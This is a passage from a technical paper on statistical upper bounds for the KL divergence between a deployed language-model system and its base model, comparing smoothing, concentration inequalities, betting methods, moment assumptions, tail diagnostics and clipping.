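The ceiling also applies to estimators that train a classifier or similar function on samples, if their guarantee is meant to be distribution-free. McAllester and Stratos tried several on correlated Gaussian variables, estimating mutual information, which is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. The true value was 106.3 nats, and each training step used 128 samples, for which ln N is 4.85. Contrastive predictive coding returned 4.85. An estimator built on the Donsker–Varadhan formula returned 62, but it was highly unstable, and it could exceed ln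 N only because it has no finite-sample guarantee. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with up to 8,192 samples per distribution. Its estimators based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula and a related one were wrong by orders of magnitude once the divergence passed about 9 nats, which is roughly ln 8,192.

An auditor who can compute q but not p needs a lower bound on the entropy of P to subtract from the average of ln(1/q), and she can get one only from counts of repeated outputs. McAllester and Stratos also prove that for any k ≥ 2 and N ≥ 50, a distribution-free lower bound computed from those counts is at most ln(2kN²), except with probability δ + 1.01/k. Their proof replaces P's rarer outputs with a set of equally likely ones, small enough to keep the entropy below ln(2kN²) but large enough that none of them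 is likely to appear twice. With N = 10,000 and k = 100, this limit is 23.7 nats. If ln(1/q) averages 1,000 nats and the true entropy is 970, the true KL is 30 nats, but the best upper bound she can hope for is around 976.

Amalanshu and colleagues also prove limits on confidence intervals for a more general quantity, the expected value of ln(p₀/p₁) under a distribution p*, which equals KL(P‖Q) when p* = p₀ = P and p₁ = Q. Their main theorem assumes the auditor knows p₀ and p₁ exactly and has N samples from p*. Any interval valid for every p* then has a width of at least (KL(p₀‖p₁) + KL(p₁‖p₀))/N with probability at least 1 − 8δ. The proof again uses mixing, this time adding a little of p₀ or p₁ to p*. If both KL divergences are 30 nats and N is 10,000, the minimum width is 0.006 nats, and they call the bound weak themselves.

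This theorem does not cover the developer's problem. It holds p₀ fixed and requires the interval to be right for samples from every p*, including systems whose densities the auditor can't compute. The developer's bound has to be right only when the samples come from the same P whose densities she is using. Her task is easier, so a limit on the harder task does not imply one on hers. Another theorem in the same paper doesn't cover her problem either, because it assumes that the auditor knows p* but has only samples from p₀ and p₁, whereas the developer can compute q.

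They also state that the width is at least KL(p*‖p₀) + KL(p*‖p₁) − 2 ln N. This holds for an auditor who knows p* and has N samples from each of p₀ and p₁, by the mixture argument of McAllester and Stratos. Mixing 1/N of p* into p₀ raises the average of ln(p₀/p₁) under p* to at least KL(p*‖p₁) − ln N, mixing it into p₁ lowers the average to at most ln N − KL(p*‖p₀), and the interval has to cover both. The bound fails for an auditor who knows p₀ and p₁. If ln(p₀/p₁) always lies between −1 and 1, the interval from −1 to 1 is valid for every p* and has width 2, however far p* is from both. The developer computes both densities, so the hidden-mass argument applies instead.

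### Verifying differential privacy from outside

Privacy researchers met the same obstacle when they asked whether an outsider can check a privacy claim by running the software. Pure differential privacy requires that, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the log ratio between the two output distributions never exceeds some limit c. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, consider a tester who can run the algorithm on any database she chooses. They prove that no finite number of runs lets her accept private algorithms and reject ones that are far from private, each with probability at least 2/3.

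The proof uses algorithms with two possible outputs, one of them rare. A private algorithm produces the rare output with probability e^(−s−c) on one database and e^(−s) on the other, so the log ratio is c. A non-private algorithm behaves the same way on the first database but produces the rare output with probability e^(−2s) on the other, so the log ratio is s − c. The tester needs on the order of e^s/s runs to tell the two algorithms apart. The quantity e^s/s is already about 24 million at s = 20, and s can be arbitrarily large.

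Gilbert and McMillan add that many of their results extend easily to privacy definitions based on Rényi divergence, because two distributions can be almost the same in total variation and still have infinite privacy parameters. Approximate differential privacy instead limits a hockey-stick divergence, which rises by at most (1 + e^c)α when each distribution changes by α in total variation. It can be tested with a finite number of runs, though that number grows with the number of possible outputs.

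*Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) narrows the task to testing one fixed pair of databases, which is closer to certifying one P against one Q. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the impossibility for pure privacy to procedures that only try to disprove a claim.

### Finite vocabularies and lengths

A language model does have a finite assumption-free bound on KL, because L has a maximum when the vocabulary and output length are finite. The bound is ln(1/q) for the base's least likely output, and its size depends on how far apart the base's scores can be. If the developer can prove that the scores span at most 80 points at every step, every token has a probability of at least e^-80/128,000, and no log ratio exceeds 1,000 × (80 + 11.76), or 91,760 nats. Without such a proof, she has only the limits of the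 number format. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as 3 × 10^38, so the resulting bound is finite but too large to be useful.

A sample allows a bound below 91,760, but the improvement is limited. Suppose some string has a log ratio close to 91,760, and we alter P by choosing a random slice of its ordinary outputs with total probability 0.0003 and moving that probability onto the string. The altered system's KL is about 30 + 0.0003 × 91,760, or 57.5 nats, and 5% of its samples do not contain the string. Averaged over the choice of slice, the samples without the string have the same distribution as samples from P. If U were below 57.5 in more than a fifth of P's samples, it would be too low for some altered system in more than 1% of that system's samples. So any valid 99% bound is at least 57.5 in at least 80% of samples from P, whose true KL is 30.

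The size of the output space matters for privacy testing too. Gilbert and McMillan show that pure privacy becomes testable if the tester also has a description of the algorithm's output distributions, even an untrusted one. The test then needs at least on the order of 1/β runs, where β is the probability of the least likely output. In the running example, β is below 10^-5107.

KL(P‖Q) no longer has a finite maximum if the base samples only from the few dozen most likely tokens at each step, as many systems do, because the base then gives most strings zero probability. If P produces one of those strings once in a billion outputs, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, yet 99.999% of samples of 10,000 outputs do not contain that string.

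## Bounding KL when the log ratio has a known cap

If the developer can prove that L never exceeds some number M, then a slice of probability 0.00046 that the sample misses adds at most 0.00046 × M to the KL, so a finite upper bound exists. The proof has to come from how the two distributions are built, not from the largest log ratio in the sample. With M = 80, the formulas below would give a bound of about 31 nats in the running example, but a few nonsense strings that the sample missed would make that bound false.

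### Where a cap can come from

If the base's probabilities have a known minimum, L is capped, because L is at most ln(1/q(x)). The cap of 91,760 nats came from such a minimum, but relying on it requires a proof that the base's scores span at most 80 points. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rejected a worst-case limit derived from the network itself because it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

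They used smoothing instead, which means mixing a small share λ of a broad distribution into Q so that q is never close to zero. At each step, their smoothed model gives a token the probability

q̃(token) = (1 − λ) q(token) + λ/V,

where V is the vocabulary size. No token then costs more than ln(V/λ) nats. They needed this to bound the loss of language models on new text, where the log loss has no obvious tail behaviour to assume. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same device.

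The developer can instead smooth whole sequences. Her reference distribution follows the base with probability 1 − λ, and with probability λ it picks every token uniformly at random until it picks the end marker or reaches 1,000 tokens. Every possible output has probability at least λV^-1000, so M = 1,000 ln V + ln(1/λ). With either kind of smoothing, she needs only the smoothed base's probabilities at the sampled outputs. She can compute these from numbers she already has, without running the smoothed base.

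| | Per token, λ = 0.001 | Per token, λ = 0.000001 | Per sequence, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap M (nats) | 18,670 | 25,580 | 11,767 |
| Base outputs affected | 63% contain a random token | 0.1% contain a random token | 0.1% are random throughout |
| Largest rise in the observed mean (nats) | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last row reflects the small amount of probability that smoothing takes from ordinary text.

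Lotfi and colleagues found that per-token mixing worked better than mixing whole documents. This is probably because, under per-token mixing, a token to which the model assigned almost no probability adds at most ln(V/λ) to the log loss, and the model's predictions for the rest of the document still count. In the running example, no observed log ratio exceeds 80, so there are no such extreme losses to fix, and the smaller cap from whole-document mixing matters more.

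No smoothed base can have a cap on ln(1/q) much smaller than 11,767 nats. There are about V^1000 full-length outputs and their probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one has probability of about V^-1000 or less, which makes its ln(1/q) at least about 11,760 nats. The cap on L can be much smaller if the reference is a mixture that includes P, or if the deployed system limits its own ratio or picks the best of a few base outputs.

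McAllester and Stratos apply a cap to the cross-entropy, the average of ln(1/q(x)) under P. If ln(1/q(x)) always lies between 0 and F_max, their theorem puts the true cross-entropy within

F_max × √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the sample average, with probability at least 1 − δ. They add in a footnote that a language model has such an F_max if it ultimately backs off to a uniform distribution over characters. With F_max = 11,767 and 10,000 outputs, the margin is 192 nats.

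An auditor who can compute q but not p still lacks the entropy of P, so this solves only half her problem. In their Gaussian experiment, McAllester and Stratos estimated two entropies with fitted models and subtracted one from the other. The result was within about 2 nats of the true value, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The developer can also compute p, so she can apply the same kind of theorem directly to L+, whose average is 30 nats instead of about 1,000.

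### Hoeffding's bound and a sharper one

Write m for the sample mean of L+ and c for ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 at 99% confidence. A bound on the mean of L+ also bounds KL, so Hoeffding's inequality, in its one-sided form, gives

KL ≤ m + M √(c/2n).

With per-sequence smoothing, the bound is 30 + 11,767 × 0.01517, or about 209 nats. The margin is 1.5% of M regardless of the sampled outputs, as if 1.5% of all outputs could have log ratios at the cap without any appearing in the sample. The chance that 10,000 sampled outputs would miss a group that large is about 10^-66.

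A better bound uses the fact that L+ is never negative and its mean is much smaller than M. *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables* (Maurer, 2003) gives a short proof of the main step.

1. For any x ≥ 0, e^-x ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Hence, for any β ≥ 0, the mean of e^(−βL+) is at most exp(−β E[L+] + β² E[L+²]/2).
2. Multiply over n independent outputs and choose the best β. The probability that the sample mean falls short of the true mean by t or more is then at most exp(−n t² / (2 E[L+²])).
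3. Because L+ never exceeds M, L+² is at most M × L+, so E[L+²] ≤ M × E[L+].
4. Set the probability in step 2 equal to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean μ satisfies μ − m ≤ √(2Mcμ/n).

Solving this as a quadratic in √μ gives

KL ≤ m + Mc/n + √( (Mc/n)² + 2Mcm/n ).

For the running example, Mc/n is 5.4 and the square-root term is 18.8, so the bound is about 54 nats. Per-token smoothing gives a bound of up to 64 nats at λ = 0.001 and 71 nats at λ = 0.000001. Without smoothing, a proven cap of 91,760 would give a bound of 138 nats.

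The term Mc/n is the cap M times the hidden mass c/n. Here c/n is 0.00046, the probability of the largest slice that 10,000 outputs have a 1% chance of missing, and in the worst case every output in that slice has log ratio M. Any valid method has to add most of this term. As in the argument about finite vocabularies, moving a random slice of probability 0.0003 onto an output at the cap shows that if the true KL is 30, any valid 99% bound is at least 33.5 in at least 80% of samples. If every sampled log ratio were zero, the formula would give 2Mc/n, or 10.8 nats, instead of the exact answer of 5.4, because it counts the hidden mass twice.

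The square root allows for a different possibility, that one output in 390 has a log ratio at the cap and the rest have a log ratio of zero, which gives an average of 30. The number of outputs at the cap would then vary a lot between samples, and so would the sample average.

Maurer's bound beats Hoeffding's when the true mean is below a quarter of the cap, which here is about 2,900 nats. Maurer also notes that Hoeffding's paper contains a tighter bound for outputs that all share the same cap. It is the largest u for which

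(m/M) ln(m/u) + (1 − m/M) ln( (1 − m/M)/(1 − u/M) ) ≤ c/n,

and in the example it is about 52 nats, little better than 54. Both formulas use only the sample mean, so neither takes advantage of the fact that the observed log ratios all lie between 0 and 80.

### Using the spread of the sample

If the developer knew the variance of L+, she could use Bennett's inequality, whose margin is √(2 × variance × c/n) + Mc/3n. She doesn't, and the sample variance may be far too low for the same reason that the sample mean may be. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that with high probability the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by no more than about M √(2 ln(2/δ)/n). Putting this into Bennett's inequality gives the empirical Bernstein bound,

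KL ≤ m + √( 2v ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where v is the sample variance of L+.

Values between 0 and 80 with an average of 30 have a variance of at most 1,500, so the sample standard deviation is at most 39. The proof has to allow for a true standard deviation of up to 422, because a few unseen outputs near M could produce it. The bound is at most 46 nats. Only 1.3 nats of its 16-nat margin depend on the spread of the sample. The rest again allows for probability mass the sample may have missed, and is about 2.7 times Mc/n.

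Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get closer to the minimum charge. Divide each L+ by M to get a number X between 0 and 1. For each candidate value u of the mean of X, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, output by output, that the true mean is lower than u. Each output multiplies her capital by

1 + s(u − X),

where the stake s is between 0 and 1/(1 − u) and may depend only on earlier outputs. If the true mean is u, the game is fair, and the chance that her capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The developer can therefore reject every u at which the capital reaches 100. The largest u left, multiplied by M, is her 99% upper bound.

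In the running example, a candidate mean of 37.3 nats gives u = 0.00317, and a typical X is around 0.00255. If the gambler stakes three quarters of the maximum, their capital grows by about 0.046% per output and reaches 100 times its starting value after 10,000 outputs. The bound is therefore about 37 nats.

At the maximum stake, the bound has a closed form:

U = M × ( 1 − δ^(1/n) × G ), where G is the geometric mean of 1 − X over the sample.

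In the example the bound is about 35.5 nats, almost exactly m + Mc/n. But the maximum stake is risky, because a single output at the cap makes G zero and raises the bound to M. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keep the stake strictly below the maximum and suggest one half or three quarters of it. At three quarters, the gambler loses 75% of her capital on an output at the cap, but she can earn it back.

In their simulations, betting roughly matched the older methods on fair coin flips, which have the largest possible variance, and did much better on lopsided data with low variance. Log ratios under a large cap are an extreme case of lopsided, low-variance data, since their sample standard deviation is at most 0.33% of the range. *STaR-Bets* (2025) points out that betting strategies designed to have low regret against a fixed stake work very well for monitoring a growing sample but do not give the narrowest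 intervals when the sample size is fixed in advance.

The table shows 99% upper bounds in nats for M = 11,767, assuming the sample mean stays at 30 and no sampled log ratio exceeds 80.

| Method | 10,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs | 1,000,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a bound of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 209 | 86 | 48 | 319 million |
| Sharper bound from E[L+²] ≤ M E[L+] | 54 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 3.4 million |
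| Empirical Bernstein, at most | 46 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 202,000 |
| Betting at three quarters of the maximum stake | 37.3 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 76,000 |

The developer has to choose the method before she sees the outputs, or else run all four at δ/4 each and report the smallest bound. She also has to fix λ in advance or split δ across the values she tries. Trying ten values at δ/10 each raises c from 4.6 to 6.9. Lotfi and colleagues account for the choice of λ by counting the mixing share as one more parameter of the model whose loss they bound.

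*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a formula for the best per-token share λ in advance. If a bound adds C nats for each nat of cap, the best λ is about C/(1 + C). For the sharper bound in the running example, C is roughly 0.0009, so λ = 0.001 is close to the best.

Shortening the outputs tightens the bound as much as using a better formula. If each output has at most 100 tokens, M falls to about 1,183, and the sharper formula gives an upper bound of 36 nats for a mean of 30 nats with the original 10,000 outputs.

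### What the certificate covers

All these bounds limit the divergence from the smoothed base, but not from the original base Q. An output with a log ratio of 100,000 against Q has a log ratio of at most 11,767 against the smoothed base. If P gives such outputs a small probability and the samples miss them, the certificate can be correct while KL(P‖Q) is far above it. The developer therefore needs a new argument that the smoothed base is safe.

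That argument is hard to make with per-token smoothing at λ = 0.001. About 63% of full-length outputs contain a random token, and after that token the base continues a text it would almost never have written. Tests of the original base are poor evidence about these continuations. If one in a million of these continuations were harmful, the smoothed base would produce harm with probability 6 × 10^-7, even if the original base did so with probability 10^-20.

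Per-sequence smoothing is much easier to defend because it keeps random outputs separate from ordinary ones. The smoothed base's probability of a harmful event A is at most Q(A) + λ × (the chance that random tokens are harmful). At λ = 0.001, the developer has to argue that random tokens are almost never harmful. This is plausible if A is a working exploit, but false if A includes any unreadable output. She can largely avoid the argument by making λ smaller. M depends on λ only through ln(1/λ), so lowering λ to 10^-20 raises M from 11,767 to 11,806 and the sharper bound by 0.05 nats. The smoothed base's probability of any event is then at most 10^-20 above the original's. Using the same λ per token would make M about 57,800 and the bound about 105 nats.

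A bound of 54 nats is also too weak to rule out a harm that is rare under the smoothed base. If the base produces the harm with probability 10^-20, the two-bin inequality still allows a deployed system that produces it every time, since that requires a KL of only 46 nats. To certify P(A) below one in a hundred, the developer would need a base probability under 10^-2358. Even if she knew the KL was exactly 30, the base probability would have to be under 10^-1305.

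Smoothing prevents the base from assigning probabilities that small to most harms. Let A be the set of outputs containing a particular 20-token phrase. A random 1,000-token text contains the phrase with probability about 10^-99, so at λ = 0.001 the smoothed base produces it with probability at least 10^-102, however rarely the original base does. A KL bound of 54 nats then cannot certify that P(A) is below about 0.23. Lowering λ to 10^-20 reduces this limit to 0.20.

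## Bounding KL with a moment assumption

Smoothing gives the developer a cap on L, but her certificate then covers divergence from the smoothed base instead of the original Q. She can keep Q if she replaces the cap with the assumption that the mean of L+² under P is at most a known number v. With v = 2,000, the 99% upper bound in the running example is 31.4 nats, compared with 37 to 54 for the better methods under smoothing, but that value of v is hard to justify.

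### The bound

Maurer's proof needs the cap only at its third step. Before that, it limits the probability that the sample mean m of L+ falls short of the true mean by t or more, and with E[L+²] ≤ v that limit is exp(−nt²/2v). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL ≤ m + √( 2v ln(1/δ) / n ).

In the running example, the margin is √(2 × 2,000 × 4.605 / 10,000), or 1.36 nats. About 18,400 outputs would bring the bound down to 31 nats.

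The moment assumption limits how much unseen outputs can add to the KL. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a set of outputs with probability ε adds at most √(vε). A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 1% chance of missing a set with probability 0.00046, which can add at most 0.96 nats, and the bound's margin is √2 times that. A better formula could tighten the bound only slightly. Suppose the ordinary log ratios have a standard deviation of 8. Moving a random slice of probability 0.0003 onto a string with a log ratio of about 1,860 keeps the mean square below 2,000 and raises the KL to about 30.5, so any valid 99% bound must be at least 30.5 in at least 80% of samples.

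A bound on the variance of L+ also works. Bennett's inequality requires a limit only on how far one value can fall below the mean, and L+ cannot fall below zero. If the mean is at least 30 and the mean square is at most 2,000, the variance is at most 1,100 and the margin is about 1.0 nats.

### When the variance is infinite

If the mean of L+² is infinite, a moment of lower order can take its place. Maurer's proof starts from the inequality e^-w ≤ 1 − w + w²/2. More generally, for any s between 1 and 2 and any w ≥ 0,

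e^-w ≤ 1 − w + w^s/s.

To see why, compare the slopes of e^-w − 1 + w and w^s/s, which are both zero at w = 0. The slope of the first is 1 − e^-w, which is at most 1 and at most w, and so at most w^(s−1), the slope of the second. If the mean of L+^s is at most v_s, the same argument gives

KL ≤ m + v_s^(1/s) × ( s ln(1/δ) / ((s − 1)n) )^((s−1)/s).

At s = 2 this is the earlier formula. At s = 1.5 the margin shrinks only as n^(−1/3). If L+ has a mean square of at most 2,000, its moment of order 1.5 is at most 299. A developer who assumed only this weaker condition would get a bound of 35.0 nats in the running example.

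The formula also applies to the powers-of-two example, whose moment of order 1.4 is about 25.5. So with 10,000 outputs, the bound is 1.6 nats above the sample mean.

This slower rate is unavoidable. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves that when only a moment of order 1 + α is known, every estimator of the mean has, for some distribution, an error of order (ln(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)) with probability at least δ. The proof uses two variables that are almost always zero, but one occasionally equals c and the other −c, so a sample of zeros could have come from either. A log ratio cannot have the rare large negative value, but an event of probability ε can still contribute as much as v_s^(1/s) × ε^((s−1)/s) to the KL. With ε = ln(1/δ)/n, the margin in the formula is at most 1.45 times this maximum contribution.

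### What robust estimators add

The plain average works for this upper bound, although statisticians usually advise against it for heavy-tailed data. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proves that for some distributions with variance v, the average is off by about √(v/(nδ)) with probability δ, which is 4.5 nats for v = 2,000. The excess error comes from samples that contain a rare, extreme value. Since L+ is never negative, such a value can only push the average up, which leaves the upper bound valid. The proof above limits the downward error of the plain average.

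Robust estimators can make the bound tighter in the unlucky samples. Median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so one extreme value spoils only one block. Catoni's estimator starts from the fact that the sample mean is the θ at which the differences X − θ sum to zero. It replaces each difference with ψ(a(X − θ)), where a is a small constant and

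ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and −ψ(−x) for x < 0.

ψ(x) is close to x when x is near zero, so ordinary values contribute almost unchanged, while very large ones contribute only logarithmically. In the running example a is about 0.00068, so this compression matters for values around 1,500 nats or more above the centre. A trimmed mean uses half the sample to choose cut-off points, clips the other half to those points, and averages the clipped values.

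Suppose one output in a million has a log ratio of 30,000 and the rest average 30 with a standard deviation of 8. The KL is then 30.03, and the mean square is about 1,860, so the moment assumption holds with v = 2,000. About one sample of 10,000 outputs in a hundred contains such an output, which raises the sample's average to 33. The table gives 99% upper bounds in nats. The constants for median-of-means and the trimmed mean come from Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

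| Estimate | Sample without the rare output | Sample with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, one-sided bound | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| Catoni's estimator | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Median-of-means, 37 blocks | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.7 | 44.7 |

Catoni's estimator improves on the plain average by 2.2 nats in one sample out of a hundred and is almost no worse in the others. Median-of-means is worse than the plain average even in that one sample, because its proven constant is four times larger than Catoni's. Lugosi and Mendelson note that the constant √2 in Catoni's guarantee is the best possible. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends his method to moments of order between 1 and 2.

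Both Catoni's estimator and median-of-means require choosing the confidence level in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable, since no single estimator achieves Gaussian-like error at both a moderate and a very high confidence level for every distribution with finite variance. The one-sided bound avoids this problem because the developer computes m once and changes only the margin when she moves from 99% to 99.9% confidence.

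### Why v has to come from outside the sample

All of these margins depend on v. Catoni writes that if we know only that the variance is finite, we can't compute a confidence interval from the data. He can still choose a good estimate by computing intervals for a series of assumed variances and taking the middle of the smallest one that overlaps all the larger ones. The error of that estimate is small relative to the true standard deviation, but the developer doesn't know that value, so she still has no number to put in a certificate. Algorithms that rely on such estimators therefore take v as an input. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), which studies repeated choices among options with uncertain rewards, assumes a known upper limit on the variance of every option.

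One alternative to assuming v is to assume a limit on the kurtosis. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and has no units, so a developer might find a limit on it easier to defend. If she assumes a kurtosis of at most 40, Catoni's method estimates the variance from 10,000 outputs to within a factor of about 1.35 at 99.5% confidence. A sample with a standard deviation of 8 would then give a bound of about 30.3 nats. But a string of probability 0.0001 that supplies most of the variance makes the kurtosis about 10,000. Assuming a kurtosis of at most 40 therefore rules out the outputs that the sample is likely to miss, just as assuming v does.

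Devroye and colleagues show that symmetry about the mean can also substitute for knowing the variance. This is a strong assumption for log ratios, because the lower tail of L is exponential for every P and Q, so symmetry makes the upper tail exponential too. The mean is then also the median, and the developer could use roughly the 5,117th smallest of her 10,000 log ratios as a 99% upper bound on KL. Two Gaussians with equal variance satisfy the assumption. Moving one output in 10,000 onto a nonsense string breaks it, and 37% of samples of 10,000 would not include that string.

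### Assuming a finite Rényi divergence

Another way to control the tail is to assume that a Rényi divergence of some order α above 1 is at most a known number D. By the definition of D_α, the mean of e^((α−1)L) under P is e^((α−1)D_α), so Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds K times its mean with probability at most 1/K) gives

P(L ≥ t) ≤ e^(−(α−1)(t − D)).

The upper tail of L is then at least as light as that of D plus an exponential variable with mean 1/(α − 1), which gives a value for v:

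E[L+²] ≤ D² + 2D/(α − 1) + 2/(α − 1)².

Suppose the developer assumes that the Rényi divergence of order 1.1 is at most 33 nats. Then v is 1,949 and the bound on KL is 31.3 nats. The assumption alone implies that KL is at most 33 nats, because KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1 and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. The 10,000 outputs therefore improve the bound by only 1.7 nats.

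She would also do better to use the assumed Rényi bound directly. For a harm A that the base produces with probability 10^-20, a KL of 31.3 nats gives P(A) ≤ 0.70, while a Rényi divergence of 33 nats at order 1.1 gives P(A) ≤ 0.31. Using an unproven Rényi bound to certify KL is close to circular, because it assumes something stronger than the conclusion. If she can prove a Rényi bound from how the system works, as privacy researchers do when they add noise from a known distribution, the reasoning is sound, but then she hardly needs the KL certificate.

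A sample can show that an assumed bound on Rényi divergence is too small. If the order-2 divergence is D₂, the chance that any of 10,000 log ratios reaches 80 is at most 10,000 × e^(D₂−80), which is below 1% if D₂ is under 66. The observed value of 80 therefore rules out a D₂ below 66 at 99% confidence, but no sample can rule out a much larger D₂.

Work on density estimation has long used assumptions of this kind. Grünwald and Mehta note that earlier theorems relating KL to Rényi-type divergences usually required bounded likelihood ratios or exponential tails. Their witness condition is weaker than either.

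### Trying to estimate v from the sample

The sample's own mean square is an unreliable source for v because the sample can miss rare outputs with large log ratios. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a particular string with a log ratio of 100,000, and the log ratios of the rest have mean 30 and standard deviation 8. The string contributes 10 of the 40 nats of KL and raises the mean of L+² to about one million. A sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing the string and a 37% chance of containing it exactly once.

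| 99% upper limit (nats) | String missing | String appears once |
|---|---|---|
| Average plus 2.33 standard errors | 30.2 | 63 |
| Bootstrap | 30.2 | 70 |
| Moment bound, v estimated from the sample | 30.9 | 70 |
| Moment bound, correct v | 60.4 | 70 |

The bootstrap limit is the 99th percentile of the resample means. When the string is missing, the first three limits in the table are at least about 9 nats too low. A safety factor helps only if it is large enough for the string. Multiplying the estimated v by ten raises the bound to 33, and reaching the correct value would take a factor of about 1,000.

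The developer could instead test the limit that v puts on how often outputs have large log ratios. By Markov's inequality, P(L ≥ t) is at most v/t². With v = 2,000, outputs with a log ratio of 10,000 or more, such as a 1,000-token version of Kwa and colleagues' nonsense string, have a total probability of at most one in 50,000. To confirm this at 99% confidence, she would need about 230,000 outputs, none with a log ratio that high. For log ratios of 100,000 or more, the limit is one in five million, and she would need 23 million outputs. Each tenfold increase in t requires a hundred times as much data. Passing at every t she tried would still not prove that the mean square is below 2,000.

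She may still have good reason to assume some v. For example, she may know that training never rewarded strings that are nearly impossible under the base model, or that a filter blocks them. The certificate's 99% confidence then holds only if her argument for v is right.

### Diagnosing the tail

A formal check of the tail comes from importance sampling, where statisticians draw from one distribution and weight each draw by a density ratio to estimate averages under another. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) study when the largest weights make such an estimate unreliable. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of tail curves with a shape parameter k, to the M largest of S ratios, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S (300 for 10,000 draws). If k is positive, moments of order below 1/k are finite and higher ones are not.

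| Fitted k | What the theory and their simulations show for importance sampling |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Estimates are very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Variance is finite, but the error of plain averages grows as k nears 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Variance is infinite, but estimates with smoothed weights are still usable |
| 0.7 to 1 | The mean exists, but estimates converge too slowly to be useful |
| 1 or more | The mean does not exist |

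Smoothing replaces the M largest ratios with the values expected under the fitted curve. Practitioners now lower the 0.7 cut-off for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more.

The developer can fit the same curve to her values of L+. A tail that falls as t^(−3/2), as in the powers-of-two example, has k = 2/3. This is below the 0.7 cut-off, but the mean square would be infinite, so she could use only the bound for moments of order below 1.5. The bound with v requires k below 1/2.

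She can also fit it to the ratios p/q themselves, which gives evidence about the Rényi assumption. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Yes, but Did It Work?* that when the draws come from q, the Rényi divergence of p from q is finite up to order 1/k and infinite above it. They use k to judge whether an approximation q to a Bayesian posterior p is close enough, and accept it if k is below 0.7. Drawing from q suits distributions that are close together. Outputs sampled from the base almost never have large log ratios, so they would reveal almost nothing about a KL of 30. If the developer draws from P instead, the divergence is finite up to order 1 + 1/k.

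Yao and colleagues also prove that looking at only one coordinate of the data can make the tail seem lighter but not heavier. Similarly, a check on the final answers alone may pass when a check on the hidden reasoning and answers together would fail.

A high k is good evidence against the assumption. If the fit to L+ gave 0.9, the developer should give up v = 2,000. A low k is much weaker evidence for the assumption, because the curve is fitted only to the 300 largest values she drew. The fit relies on a theorem that a generalized Pareto curve approximates the tails of most textbook distributions as the sample grows and the threshold rises. A few strings with values far above all the others depart from that pattern, and if the sample misses them, k is the same as if they did not exist.

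The check can pass even when the sample contains the string. If one of the 300 largest values is 100,000 and the others come from a Gaussian tail, a rough maximum-likelihood calculation gives k of about 0.4, which correctly indicates a finite variance. But the true mean square is about one million, and k cannot be used to tell whether it is below 2,000.

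## Clipping log ratios in the estimate

The developer could also try to avoid the tail by clipping, which replaces every log ratio above a chosen threshold M with M before averaging. The result is the truncated mean, which has already given her a lower bound on KL of 28.1 nats. Clipped values never exceed M, so the bounds for capped log ratios apply to their average, even without proof that L itself is capped. But those bounds limit only the mean of min(L, M), which is below the KL whenever P can produce an output with L above M.

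### What clipping removes

The gap between the two means is

KL(P‖Q) − E[min(L, M)] = E[(L − M)+] = ∫ P(L > t) dt, for t from M upward,

where (L − M)+ is the amount by which L exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. The integral adds up the tail probabilities above M, so outputs of tiny probability matter if their log ratios are large enough.

In the earlier example, the system has a KL of 40 nats, 10 of which come from a string that has a log ratio of 100,000 and makes up one output in 10,000. With M = 200, P(L > t) is 0.0001 for t between 200 and 100,000, so the truncated mean is 30.02, about 10 nats below the KL. The empirical Bernstein bound on 10,000 clipped values would be about 30.5. This is a valid upper bound on the truncated mean, but it is 9.5 nats below the KL.

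The textbook limit on the plain average fails only in the 37% of samples that miss the string, while the limit on the truncated mean fails in practically every sample, even with more data. A million outputs would contain the string about 100 times, which would bring the plain average close to 40, but clipping would cut the string's log ratio to 200 each time.

### Adding the missing part back

To get an upper bound on KL, the developer has to add a limit on the gap, which requires an assumption about the tail. Suppose the mean of L+² is at most v, a number that again has to come from outside the sample. Since (L − 2M)² is never negative, L − M is at most L²/(4M). Averaging over outputs gives

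E[(L − M)+] ≤ v/(4M).

For v = 2,000 and M = 200, the correction is 2.5 nats. The gap equals 2.5 nats if one output in 80 has a log ratio of 400 and no other output has one above zero. Integrating the Markov bound on the tail, v/t², from M upward would give 10 nats, four times as much.

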